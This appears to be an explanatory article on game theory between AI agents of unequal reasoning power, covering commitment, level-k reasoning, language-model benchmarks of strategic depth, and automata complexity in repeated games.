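# Game Theory Between AI Agents of Unequal Reasoning Power

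## What does it mean for one player to out-reason another?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other decision-makers choose. Its textbook models assume that all players reason equally well, and that each works out what the others will do while assuming they are doing the same. Real players differ in their ability to reason, and software agents can differ enormously. An AI agent that bargains or trades for its owner may meet an agent with a small fraction of its computing power, or one whose code it can read. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose agents deal with outsiders' agents, describes one risk of such encounters, which is that an agent finds a flaw in its counterparty and builds a strategy around it. The stronger agent is better able to do this.

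The stronger reasoner is the player better able to work out what the other will do, and the weaker reasoner is the one less able to do so. The stronger reasoner's extra foresight helps it come out ahead in some games, makes no difference in others, and makes it lose in a few.

### Games, strategies and equilibria

A game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that measures how good the outcome is for that player. A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does.

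A pure strategy is one action played for certain. A mixed strategy is a random choice among actions with fixed probabilities, such as playing heads half the time and tails half the time, and its value is its average payoff. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Many games have several equilibria, and the definition does not select among them.

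Games also differ in how far the players' interests clash. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain equals the other's loss. In a mixed-motive game, interests partly overlap, so some outcomes are better than others for both sides. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how systems of AI agents can fail, classifies the vast majority of real strategic interactions as mixed-motive.

Three small games serve as examples throughout. In each table, the first number is the payoff to the player who picks the row, and the second is the payoff to the player who picks the column.

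In Matching Pennies, each player shows one side of a coin. The row player wins if the sides match, and the column player wins if they differ.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

This is a zero-sum game, and no pair of pure strategies is stable, because the loser would always want to switch. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each option with equal probability, and each gets an average payoff of 0.

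The Prisoner's Dilemma has mixed motives.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects gets 5 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, while a player who cooperates gets 3 and 0 respectively. Defection is therefore the best response to either move, so both players defect and each gets 1, though each would have gotten 3 if both had cooperated. Game theorists label the four payoffs T (temptation, 5), R (reward, 3), P (punishment, 1) and S (the sucker's payoff, 0).

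In Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other and each must swerve or dare.

| | Swerve | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **Dare** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Chicken has a mixed equilibrium as well as two pure ones, in which one driver dares and the other swerves. If the other driver dares with probability *q*, the expected payoff is −*q* for swerving and 1 − 11*q* for daring. These are equal at *q* = 1/10, so in the mixed equilibrium each driver dares one time in ten, each has an expected payoff of −0.1, and one meeting in a hundred ends in a crash.

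### Leaders and followers

So far, both players choose at the same moment. The game changes if one of them can make a commitment, meaning a binding choice of action or rule that it cannot later revise. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* also counts choices that a player could reverse only at significant cost, and calls a commitment credible when others believe that the player will follow through. *Elements of Game Theory* (2015), a textbook, points out that in Chicken, a driver who convincingly commits to dare beats any rational opponent. The standard example is a driver who visibly disables the steering wheel before the start.

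The standard model of such situations is the Stackelberg game, which *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) defines as a game in two stages. The leader first publicly commits to a strategy, possibly a mixed one, and the follower then best-responds. The Stackelberg value is the most the leader can secure by committing. By convention, a follower who is indifferent between two replies picks the one the leader prefers.

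The value is easy to find for the three games. A leader in Chicken commits to dare, the follower swerves, and the leader gets 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the follower defects against any fixed strategy, so the leader does best to defect too and gets 1. A leader in Matching Pennies should commit to a fair coin toss, which leaves the follower nothing to exploit and yields 0. Mansour and colleagues note that a leader who is free to randomise never gets less than it would in any Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game. This result depends on the freedom to randomise, because a leader in Matching Pennies who had to commit to one side of the coin would lose every time.

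### Depth, access and timing

One player can out-reason another in at least three ways, and different players in the same game can hold different advantages.

Depth is the number of steps of "what will it think that I think" that a player can carry out. Suppose the column player in Matching Pennies tends to show heads. A row player who expects this also shows heads. A column player who foresees that reply shows tails, a row player who foresees the switch also shows tails, and so on without end. A player one step ahead of its opponent wins, but being further ahead doesn't guarantee a win. For example, a row player who wrongly expects a naive opponent to foresee its reply will show tails against heads and lose. Depth therefore helps only if the player also has a fair idea of its opponent's depth.

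A program's depth of reasoning can be an engineering quantity, whereas a human player's is a loose notion that has to be inferred from behaviour. *Will AI Trade?* (2025) models a player's rationality as computing power. Each player is a machine with finite memory, so its sequence of moves must eventually repeat a block for ever, and the length of that block differs from player to player. The model first makes every player use its full power, as in an arms race. It later lets players pretend to be weaker than they are, which would make little sense if displaying more reasoning power were always an advantage.

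Access is the ability to read or run the other player's decision procedure. It doesn't require deep reasoning, since a simple program can find out a much more sophisticated program's move by running an exact copy of it, without understanding the reasoning behind the move. Human institutions have a weak form of access. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) gives the example of a company that reads another company's bylaws. For software, access can be complete. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes a regulator that suspects trading agents of using a harmful strategy that is hard to detect in the live market. The regulator runs copies of the agents in a simulated exchange and watches what they do. It could even use the original agent after wiping its memory. An agent that might be tested this way cannot tell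 whether its next trade is real.

An experiment in *RevengeBench* (2026) varies how much access one player has to the other's code. A fixed program plays five rounds of 30 simulations each against a challenger that may rewrite its own code between rounds. In one condition, the challenger knows only the rules of the game. In another, it also has the fixed program's source code, while the fixed program gets no information about the challenger. In an intermediate condition, the challenger gets a reconstruction of the source code, which an AI system inferred from the program's behaviour. This intermediate condition shows how the advantages of reasoning and access can overlap, since a player skilled enough at inference can work out some of the information it wasn't given.

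Timing is the ability to bind oneself before the other side does. It requires neither depth nor access. In a game of chicken, a car with a rock on its accelerator is already committed to going straight. People bind themselves with contracts and deposits, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes either connecting agents to those existing devices or building new ones for them. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) built a new one in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*. The agent runs inside a controlled environment and must submit a mathematical proof that each action it requests keeps the agreed terms. A small program checks the proof, and the environment blocks the action if the proof fails. A travel agent under a contract to spend at most 2,000 euros cannot overspend, whatever its motives or reasoning ability, so long as the environment and its description of the booking tools are sound. Both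 parties can verify the environment's software before they sign.

In this design, a proof can take a long search to find but is easy to check. A weaker reasoner could therefore rely on a stronger one's commitment without being able to follow, or even inspect, the thinking behind its moves.

Changing a program's preferences can also bind it to a course of action, which is harder to do with a person. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, recall the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that a negotiator can gain by delegating to someone with different incentives. The choice of incentives is limited with a human delegate, but the owner of an AI agent can, in principle, choose its preferences quite freely. If an owner built a driver for Chicken that rated a crash at 0 instead of −10, daring would always be its best response, and an opponent who knew this would have to swerve.

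### Where prediction wins and where it loses

Give one player perfect access and nothing else. It learns the other's action for certain and then best-responds. What is that worth?

In Matching Pennies, a player who can predict the other's choice wins +1, the most the game allows, in every round. The weaker reasoner can defend itself only by randomizing in a way the predictor cannot foresee. If the predictor knows the probabilities but not the outcome of the toss, choosing heads and tails with equal probability still holds the predictor's expected payoff to 0. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some payoff to run a copy of the other. It generalizes this result to zero-sum games, proving that in equilibrium the option to simulate never leaves the simulator worse off or the simulated player better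 off.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, being able to predict the other player's move gives no advantage by itself. The predictor's best response is to defect whatever it foresees, so both players defect and get 1. If the predictor could also commit to a rule, such as cooperating exactly when it foresees cooperation, the other player would get 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, and so would cooperate.

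In Chicken, prediction can be a handicap. Suppose the weaker reasoner knows that the other driver will foresee its action, and decides to dare. The predictor foresees this and swerves, because swerving gets it −1 and daring would get it −10. The weaker reasoner gets +1. Two drivers without foresight, playing the mixed equilibrium, would each expect −0.1, so the predictor does worse than it would expect to without foresight. A commenter on the forum post *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that whoever plays Chicken with God wins, because God sees the commitment and must swerve. The commenter concludes that a sensible God would refuse to play or would change the payoffs.

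In both Matching Pennies and Chicken, a player whose exact action is foreseen acts as a leader, and the predictor acts as a follower. Kovařík and colleagues formalise this for the case where the predictor always simulates: the game becomes one in which the simulated player commits first, to a pure action. Prediction therefore gives the simulated player a way to commit, which can help or hurt it depending on the payoffs. In Matching Pennies the leader loses because it cannot randomise. In Chicken the leader does best with a pure action that the other player can see, and the equilibrium in which the predictor dares and the weaker reasoner swerves disappears.

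Chicken is unusual in this respect, but not unique. In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* (1983), the political scientist Steven Brams examined the 78 structurally distinct games in which two players have two actions each and rank the four outcomes without ties. In six of them, including Chicken, an omniscient player ends up with an inferior outcome while its opponent gets its best one. In two more, the omniscient player also does worse than its opponent, and another outcome would have been better for both.

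The paradox depends on what the weaker reasoner knows and on who commits first. If the weaker reasoner does not know that the other driver can foresee its action, it may swerve out of caution, and the predictor then gets +1. If the predictor commits to daring before the weaker reasoner has decided what to do, and the weaker reasoner sees this, the roles reverse. When both sides try to commit first, the result is a commitment race.

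Brams thought that a rule change letting both sides keep moving and countermoving after their first choices could rescue the omniscient player. In *Game theory and omniscience*, the philosopher Jeff Jordan (2023) replies that this leaves the paradox unresolved for games in the ordinary form, where each player makes one final choice. The two positions can be reconciled, because the omniscient player lost to an opponent who had committed to a choice, and a driver who can still turn the wheel after the first choice has not strictly committed.

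## How is depth of reasoning measured, and how deep do language models go?

A player's choice in Matching Pennies reveals almost nothing about how deeply it reasons, because the chain of "what will it think that I think" keeps returning to the same two actions. A player who shows tails may be thinking one step ahead or five. To measure depth in people, economists therefore looked for games in which each further step of reasoning leads to a new action, and researchers have since run the same games on language models.

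### The guessing game

Most of this work rests on level-k reasoning, a model that sorts players by the number of steps of reasoning they take. A level-0 player does not reason about others, and picks at random or takes whatever option stands out. A player at any higher level assumes that all the others are exactly one level below and best-responds to that, so a level-1 player best-responds to level-0 play and a level-2 player to level-1 play.

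In the guessing game, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. Random guesses average 50, so a level-1 player names two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player names 22.2, a level-3 player 14.8, and a level-*k* player 50 × (2/3)^*k*. The guesses approach 0 as *k* increases, and everyone naming 0 is the only Nash equilibrium. If the highest guess were any positive number, the player who made it would do better by guessing lower.

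Nagel (1995) ran the founding experiment in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*. Groups of 15 to 18 people played four rounds for a prize of 20 Deutschmarks (about $13) a round. Some groups aimed for two-thirds of the average, some for half and some for four-thirds. The 67 people in the two-thirds groups guessed 36.7 on average in the first round, and none of them chose 0. Almost half of their first guesses were close to level 1 or level 2, and the same was true in the groups that aimed for half. No more than a tenth of guesses reached level 3 or beyond.

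The winning number in a group with that average would have been 24.5. A level-2 player misses it by about 2. A level-1 player guesses about 9 too high and a level-3 player about 10 too low, so reasoning one step too many is about as bad as reasoning one step too few. A player who worked out the equilibrium and named 0 would miss by 24.5, hardly better than someone who named 50 without thinking and missed by 25.5.

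Guesses fell from round to round because people were doing the same short calculation from a lower starting point. Nagel measured each guess against the average of the round before and found that the most common depth stayed at two steps. A simpler rule fitted the changes better than increasing depth did: people who had aimed too high relative to the previous average aimed lower next time, and those who had aimed too low aimed higher. About 73% of the changes followed this rule.

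### What deep thinkers believe about everyone else

In level-k reasoning, a player believes that everyone else reasons exactly one level below it, so its beliefs about the others become less accurate as its own level rises. A level-10 player, for example, believes that everyone else is at level 9, which has not been true of any group tested.

*A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) replaced this belief with a more sensible one. In its model, a player who takes *k* steps believes that the others are spread over all the lower steps, from 0 to *k* − 1, and judges their relative proportions correctly. The player still ignores anyone who thinks as deeply or more deeply. The actual share of players who take *k* steps follows a Poisson distribution, *f*(*k*) = e^(−τ) τ^*k* / *k*!, where τ (tau) is the average number of steps.

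If τ is 1.5, 22% of players take no steps, 33% take one, 25% take two and 13% take three. A player who takes two steps assumes that everyone else is in the first two groups, split 40% to 60%. It expects an average guess of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and names two-thirds of that, 26.7. A player who takes three steps names 23.9. The same two players would name 22.2 and 14.8 under level-k reasoning.

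As *k* grows, these beliefs get closer to the truth, and eventually an extra step of reasoning changes neither the player's choice nor its payoff. So deep reasoning goes wrong in the level-k model because the deep reasoner overestimates how deeply everyone else reasons. If it has a fair idea of how shallow the others' reasoning is, its extra depth doesn't help, but it does no harm.

Camerer and colleagues estimated τ for 24 sets of guessing-game data and found a mean of 1.6 and a median of 1.3. The estimate was 1.0 for chief executives, 1.1 for a group of 80-year-olds, 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. In a version of the game whose equilibrium was 72, raising the stakes from $1 to $4 a round roughly doubled the estimate. Values between 1 and 2 also accounted for behaviour in nearly a hundred other games.

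The two-player variant rewards deeper reasoning without limit, because two-thirds of the average always lies closer to the lower number. The lower number therefore wins, and 0 can never lose. A player can work this out without estimating how deeply its opponent reasons.

### The 11–20 game

Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *The 11-20 Money Request Game*, studied a game that makes the steps easier to see. Each of two players asks for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receives it. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20 shekels. A player who isn't thinking about the other would naturally ask for 20, so a level 1 player asks for 19, a level 2 player asks for 18, and so on. The table gives a player's payoff for four requests against three opponents.

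| Own request | Other asks 20 (level 0) | Other asks 19 (level 1) | Other asks 18 (level 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20** | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| **19** | 39 | 19 | 19 |
| **18** | 18 | 38 | 18 |
| **17** | 17 | 17 | 37 |

The best request is one shekel below the opponent's. When a level-2 player meets an unthinking level-0 player, the level-2 player gets 18 shekels and the level-0 player gets 20.

The assumption about how the level-0 player behaves matters less in this game than in most. In an earlier version of the paper, Arad and Rubinstein pointed out that the levels are the same if the level-0 player picks at random. Against a random request, asking for 19 earns an average of 19 + 20 × 1/10 = 21, which is more than the certain 20 from asking for 20.

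The game has an equilibrium in which both players choose their requests at random, but none in which both requests are fixed. Each request in the random mix must earn the same 20 shekels on average. A player who asks for 19 gives up one shekel and needs a 5% chance of the bonus to make up for it, so the other player must ask for 20 with probability 5%. By the same logic, the other player must ask for 19 with probability 10%, 18 with 15%, 17 with 20%, and 16 and 15 with 25% each.

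Almost all of Arad and Rubinstein's subjects showed at most three levels of reasoning, and making the level-0 request more attractive did not make them reason more deeply. *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11-20 money request game*, by Lindner and Sutter, found the same shallow play even when people repeated the game. Under time pressure, people's choices moved closer to the equilibrium. Lindner and Sutter say this may be a coincidence, since hurried people may feel less drawn to the high requests. If distance from equilibrium measured depth, the result would mean that people reason more deeply when they have less time.

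### Depth as a choice, and as a trait that spreads

Game theorists who guess low may be better at iterating, or they may expect to be playing against other game theorists. Alaoui and Penta separate these two explanations in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*. In their model, a player keeps thinking as long as another step seems worth the effort. The effort a step takes depends on the player's ability, and its benefit depends on the game's payoffs. The player's choice also depends on how far it expects the opponent to reason. A player capable of six steps who believes the opponent will stop after one should act on two. In their experiments, Alaoui and Penta varied the stakes, what participants believed about their opponents, and what participants thought those opponents believed, and the participants' choices supported the model.

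An observed level is therefore only a lower bound on ability. A language model that chooses 22 in the guessing game may be unable to reason further, or it may expect to play against people.

In the 11–20 game, deeper reasoners would not completely displace shallow ones over time, even if types that earn more become more common. When everyone is at level 0, a level-1 newcomer earns 39, so level 1 spreads. Once everyone is at level 1, they earn 19 each, and a level-0 player who asks for 20 does better. Payoffs balance only when the shares match the equilibrium mix, with 5% of the population at level 0, 10% at level 1 and so on up to level 5. Everyone then earns an average of 20, the same as if nobody thought at all. If each step of thinking cost one shekel, the balance would shift to 10% at level 0, 20% at level 1, 30% at level 2 and 40% at level 3, and nobody would gain by going further.

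Two evolutionary models reach related conclusions in more general settings. The economist Dale Stahl found in 1993 that a player who always happens to take the action a deep reasoner would compute does equally well, and does better if the effort of thinking counts against the payoff. Erik Mohlin found in 2012 that lower levels survive alongside higher ones under plausible conditions. Shallow players would die out in the two-player guessing game, because the deeper of two level-k players always wins. Stahl's finding holds even there, since a player who always names 0 out of habit cannot lose either.

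### First estimates for language models

Payoffs are a poor guide to depth of reasoning. *CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a game in which one player chooses at random and the other predicts this perfectly and best-responds, yet the random player earns an average of 3 and the predictor 0.5. Liu and colleagues therefore estimated levels of reasoning from the pattern of choices. Six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, played each other in 15 small games for 30 rounds each, and the researchers looked for the mix of levels that best explained the 14,400 resulting choices.

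The models' average levels of reasoning were low, between about 0.4 and 1.3 depending on the model and the fitting method. The estimate rose for every model, to between 1.0 and 1.5, when players could see a record of earlier rounds. It fell for five of the six models when each player first discussed the game with an adviser, a second copy of the same model.

Liu and colleagues also found that a model's behaviour in a given game hardly changed with the opponent, and they take this as a sign that the benchmark is reliable. It could equally be a weakness in the models. The best depth of reasoning depends on the opponent, so a good player should adjust its depth when the opponent changes.

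In *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Kader and Lee (2025) ran the classic experiments on six models and collected 100 independent answers from each. Three were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering. The table gives the estimated average number of steps, τ, in three of the games.

| Model | Guessing, two-thirds of average | Guessing, four-thirds of average | 11–20 game |
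|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 (reasoning) | 4.42 | 0.95 | 1.21 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (reasoning) | 4.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 2.46 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Only the first column supports the conclusion that most of these models reason more deeply than most people. Reasoning about four-thirds of the average takes the same kind of step, but upwards, from 50 to 66.7, 88.9 and then 100. In the 11–20 game, the human subjects of 2012 scored 3.14, far above every model. Yet the models had correctly answered test questions about the rules of both games, and could name the best response when told what the others would do.

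### One action, several explanations

Kader and Lee suspect that the models had seen many guessing games with a target below the average and few with a target above it. If so, part of the high score in the first column comes from memory. This is a serious problem for any test based on a famous game, because a model can name a low number either by reasoning through four steps or by having read about the game in a textbook.

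The drop at four-thirds doesn't prove memorisation, though, because people also do badly with such targets. Camerer and colleagues put τ at or near 0 for human groups whose target was 1.1 or 1.3 times the average, and those people had presumably not memorised the other version.

Even without memory, a single action can fit several levels. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, show this with a game in which two agents divide a pool of items. Suppose that a level-0 agent, which doesn't think strategically, claims some bundle. Level 1 best responds by claiming everything else. Level 2 then claims whatever level 1 has left, which is the original bundle, so an observer cannot tell level 2 from level 0. The Prisoner's Dilemma, one of the games in CHBench, has a similar problem because every level from 1 up defects.

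The measured depth also depends on the assumed starting point. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a working draft, Teo (2026) had six Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, play the guessing game. The largest answered 44.4 almost every time. Counting from 50, this is less than one step. But 44.4 is also two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, which a player can reach in two steps by a different argument. The average can't exceed 100, so a sensible player guesses at most 66.7, and a player who expects everyone else to be sensible guesses at most 44.4. We can't tell from the answer alone which description fits the model.

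### Games in which each level has its own action

Zhang and Sarkar state that a game allows depth of reasoning to be inferred from actions only if every level up to some maximum picks a different action. They built four games that meet this condition. Three are known games with altered payoffs, and the fourth, Ring 11–20, is new. They also changed the range of requests in one of the known games, the 11–20 game, so that the published solution is no longer the best play.

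In Ring 11–20, five players sit in a circle and each asks for a number from 1 to 20. A player receives its number, plus 10 if it is exactly 3 below the left neighbour's, plus 3 if it is exactly 7 above the right neighbour's. A level-0 player asks for 20, a level-1 player for 17, a level-2 player for 14 and a level-3 player for 11. A level-4 player goes back up to 18, which earns 21, because subtracting 3 again and asking for 8 would earn only 18. The full sequence is 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13 and then 20 again, so a model can't follow it by subtracting the same number each time.

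The four models tested were Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In one condition they received a description of the opponent's level, from 0 to 9, and had to answer with the action one level higher. In the other they received only 30 of the opponent's past actions, with some random variation mixed in. The percentages below are the share of answers that were exactly correct across ten target levels, with the least random variation in the past actions.

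| Game | Told the level: Sonnet 4.6 | Told the level: other three | Shown past actions: all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 49% | 89–91% | 81–91% |
| All-pay auction | 54% | 88–93% | 10–18% |
| Nash demand game | 49% | 84–88% | 1–3% |
| Ring 11–20 | 41% | 71–87% | 55–66% |

Three of the four models can thus follow a chain of ten best responses most of the time, far more than people have managed in experiments. Sonnet 4.6 was nearly always within one level of the right answer. Zhang and Sarkar read the reasoning the models wrote before answering, and found that Sonnet 4.6 computed each best response correctly but stopped one step too early whenever the target was above level 4. The wording of the task changed at almost the same point. It described lower-level opponents in ordinary language but identified those above level 4 by number. Sonnet 4.6 may therefore have misread what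 "level 6" means rather than reached a limit on its depth of reasoning.

Accuracy fell much further when the models had to work out the opponent's level themselves. In the Nash demand game, in which two players each demand a share of a fixed sum, hardly any answers were right. When the past actions came from a level-0 opponent and a single best response would have been enough, the models often identified the opponent correctly in their written reasoning but then reasoned several steps too far.

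Models answered correctly more often when their written reasoning considered what the opponent expected them to do. Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in 40% of trials with such reasoning and 19% of trials without it, though only 6% of its trials included it. The trials also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that this reasoning caused the better answers.

These results separate two abilities that the classic games mix together. The first is carrying out a given number of reasoning steps, which current models do well. The second is working out how many steps the situation calls for. Players in real encounters are rarely told their opponent's level, so the second ability determines whether greater depth helps.

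### Do models adjust as a game goes on?

Teo proposes that language models retrieve a reasoning level from training according to the type of game and do not revise it during play. Teo tested this with a public goods game in which four players each have 20 tokens a round for ten rounds. Every token put into a common pot returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, so a selfish player contributes nothing. People typically start by contributing about half their tokens, and in the human data Teo used for comparison, contributions then fell by 0.91 tokens a round.

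The Qwen models' average contributions rose slightly over the ten rounds at every model size. The 32-billion-parameter model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, so it responded to the kind of game. But telling it that a round was the last one made almost no difference, although a selfish player has no reason to cooperate at that point.

This is good evidence that these models failed to react to events within the game, but weaker evidence about their levels of reasoning. Contributing nothing is the selfish best response whatever the others do, so contributions can't distinguish levels 1, 2 and 3. The models are also small and come from a single family released in 2024. Teo notes that larger models in another benchmark do stop cooperating in the last round.

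Kader and Lee had their six models play ten rounds of the guessing game with feedback, each against copies of itself. All of them moved towards the equilibrium, and the reasoning models reached it sooner. But Nagel's human players also moved towards the equilibrium without reasoning more deeply, so this result doesn't show that the models reasoned more deeply over the rounds.

### New games and stronger models

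Another way to avoid memorisation is to test models on new games that no one has written about. For *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates two-player card and betting games. Twelve models, ranging from Llama 3.3 70B to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, played more than 40,000 matches across 50 of these games, all of them zero-sum.

The gap between the strongest and weakest models was about three chips a game, and 5.6 chips on the eight most complex games. Shadarevian and colleagues could solve 27 of the games exactly, and ran ten of the models against a perfect equilibrium player. The five strongest broke even, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips a deal. GPT-6 Astra's decisions were as good as the best available 99.1% of the time.

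Equilibrium play is a different kind of strength from depth of reasoning about an opponent. In a zero-sum game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy at least breaks even on average over both seats, against any opponent, without needing to model that opponent. But the player gains less than they could against an opponent with a weakness. Shadarevian and colleagues measured this shortfall by having models play against fixed programs, with and without a description of the program's strategy. The description improved results by an average of 0.72 chips a game. On five games with a known best response, GPT-5.4 got 81% of the way from the worst possible reply to the best without the description, and essentially all the way with it. Llama 3.3 70B stayed at 53% in both cases, which suggests it couldn't use the information. Over all 20 games in this test, though, the data were too noisy to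 show that strong models gain more from the description than weak ones.

In these matches, written reasoning about hidden cards and later stages of the deal was associated with higher winnings, but written reasoning about the opponent brought no measurable benefit. Each match was a single deal and the models had no memory of earlier matches, so they had little chance to learn about an opponent or use what they learned.

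### Exploiting a shallower player, and setting off its alarm

A player who always reasons at the same level is predictable, and anyone who knows that level can reason one level higher. Repeating the game makes this worse for the weaker reasoner. Suppose two players repeat the 11–20 game, and the weaker one always undercuts the other's last request by one shekel. This rule is sensible against an opponent who tends to repeat the same request, but the stronger reasoner has worked it out. If the stronger reasoner's last request was 20, play can go as follows.

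| Round | Weaker asks | Stronger asks | Weaker gets | Stronger gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 18 | 19 | 38 |
| 2 | 17 | 16 | 17 | 36 |
| 3 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 34 |
| 4 | 13 | 12 | 13 | 32 |
| 5 | 11 | 20 | 11 | 20 |

The stronger reasoner requests 20 in the fifth round, which starts the cycle again. It earns an average of 32 shekels a round, and the weaker reasoner earns 15. The weaker reasoner would have earned 5 more per round by always requesting 20, which takes no reasoning.

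A player manipulated by a deeper reasoner may not be able to defend itself by thinking more deeply. If it can represent opponents only up to a certain level, none of its hypotheses will match an opponent above that level. Whatever it observes, it will settle on the closest fit among the opponents it can represent, and a manipulator can deliberately imitate one of them.

In *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024), Alon, Barnby and colleagues propose a way for the weaker reasoner to notice that something is wrong without understanding how it is being manipulated. It compares the opponent's behaviour with what its best theory of the opponent predicts. If the two differ too much, it concludes that the opponent is of a kind it can't model. They give the example of a parasite that looks like an ant and enters a colony to steal food. Its appearance may fool the guards, but they could still notice that it eats when a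 real ant would be working.

In the table above, the weaker reasoner expected a 20-shekel bonus in every round and received none in five. That is enough reason to drop its theory of the other player, even if it can't work out how that player is beating it. *ℵ-IPOMDP* pairs the alarm with a switch to a strategy that requires no theory of the opponent and works as a threat. Here the weaker reasoner could switch to the equilibrium mix of requests. No reply to that mix earns more than 20 on average, so the stronger reasoner's income would fall from 32 to at most 20. A stronger reasoner that knows about the alarm in advance therefore has a reason to take less and avoid triggering it.

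How much less depends on how sensitive the alarm is. Suppose the weaker reasoner plays 30 rounds of Matching Pennies and expects to win half. It should be suspicious if it wins five or fewer, because the chance of that against an honest opponent is about 1 in 6,000. But it would win twelve or fewer by chance 18% of the time, so a manipulator can win 60% of the rounds for quite a while before there is strong evidence against it.

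A more sensitive alarm would catch it sooner, but would also go off more often against honest players. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that a mismatch can have other causes, such as a wrong guess about what the opponent wants, but their analysis assumes that limited depth is the only one. Outside the model, a weaker reasoner with an overly sensitive alarm would punish partners just for having unusual preferences.

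## How much smarter must a player be to predict its opponent in a repeated game?

The weaker reasoner in the repeated 11–20 game lost because it followed a simple fixed rule. A complicated rule may be far harder to predict. Game theorists have shown that in zero-sum games, a player must be exponentially more complex than its opponent to predict nearly all of the opponent's moves, though this is less demanding than it sounds.

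### Strategies as small machines

In most of these results, a strategy's complexity is the size of the smallest finite automaton that can carry it out. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states, including a starting state. Its current state determines its action, and that state and the other player's action together determine its next state.

Tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, needs two states because it cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

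| State | Action | Next state if the other cooperates | Next state if the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** (start) | Cooperate | A | B |
| **B** | Defect | A | B |

If the other player cooperates, defects twice and then cooperates again, the machine passes through states A, A, B, B and A, so it cooperates twice, defects twice and then cooperates. Its only record of the past is its current state, so it plays the same way in state A in the fifth round as in the five-hundredth. A machine that cooperates for 99 rounds and defects in the 100th needs about 100 states to count the rounds. Neyman explains in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that the smallest machine that can play a strategy has exactly one state for each different way the strategy can continue after some history.

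This measures how hard a strategy is to carry out, not how hard it is to find. In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Ben-Porath (1991) suggests thinking of players with unlimited ability who must leave the play to limited devices. Someone who sends a software agent into a market is in roughly that position. The player may choose the device at random, but the device is deterministic.

### Why a somewhat larger machine gains nothing

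Suppose the two players repeat Matching Pennies forever. The weaker reasoner's machine has *k* states and the stronger reasoner's has *m*. Since both machines are deterministic, they eventually repeat a cycle of at most *k* × *m* rounds, and each player's payoff is its average payoff per round over that cycle.

The weaker reasoner can defend itself by tossing a coin *k* times before the game and building a machine that repeats the resulting sequence of moves. Its opponent would like to memorise the sequence during the first pass and exploit it during the second, but the opponent's machine has only *m* states, and the state in which it starts a pass fixes its plan for the whole pass. Any single plan predicts about half of a random sequence. If *k* is 1,000, the chance that a given plan predicts 600 or more moves is below one in a billion. A machine with a million states has a million plans,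 so the chance that any of them does this well is below one in a thousand.

Ben-Porath's main theorem (1993) extends this argument to every zero-sum game. If *m* is a polynomial function of *k*, such as *k*², the average payoff approaches the equilibrium payoff of the one-shot game as both machines grow. The stronger reasoner therefore gains nothing in the limit, and the same is true whenever (ln *m*)/*k* goes to 0.

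Neyman proves that a machine sufficiently larger than its opponent can secure nearly the equilibrium payoff without randomizing, by repeating a well-chosen fixed sequence of moves. In Matching Pennies, such a sequence is as good as random against an opponent with too few states to follow it.

### The threshold for complete prediction

A large enough machine can beat every small one. Ben-Porath proved this with a machine that watches its opponent's moves until it has identified which of the possible small machines it is facing, then plays a best response. This method is demanding because, with two actions per player, there are 2^*k* × *k*^(2*k*) possible machines with *k* states, or about 10²³ when *k* is 10.

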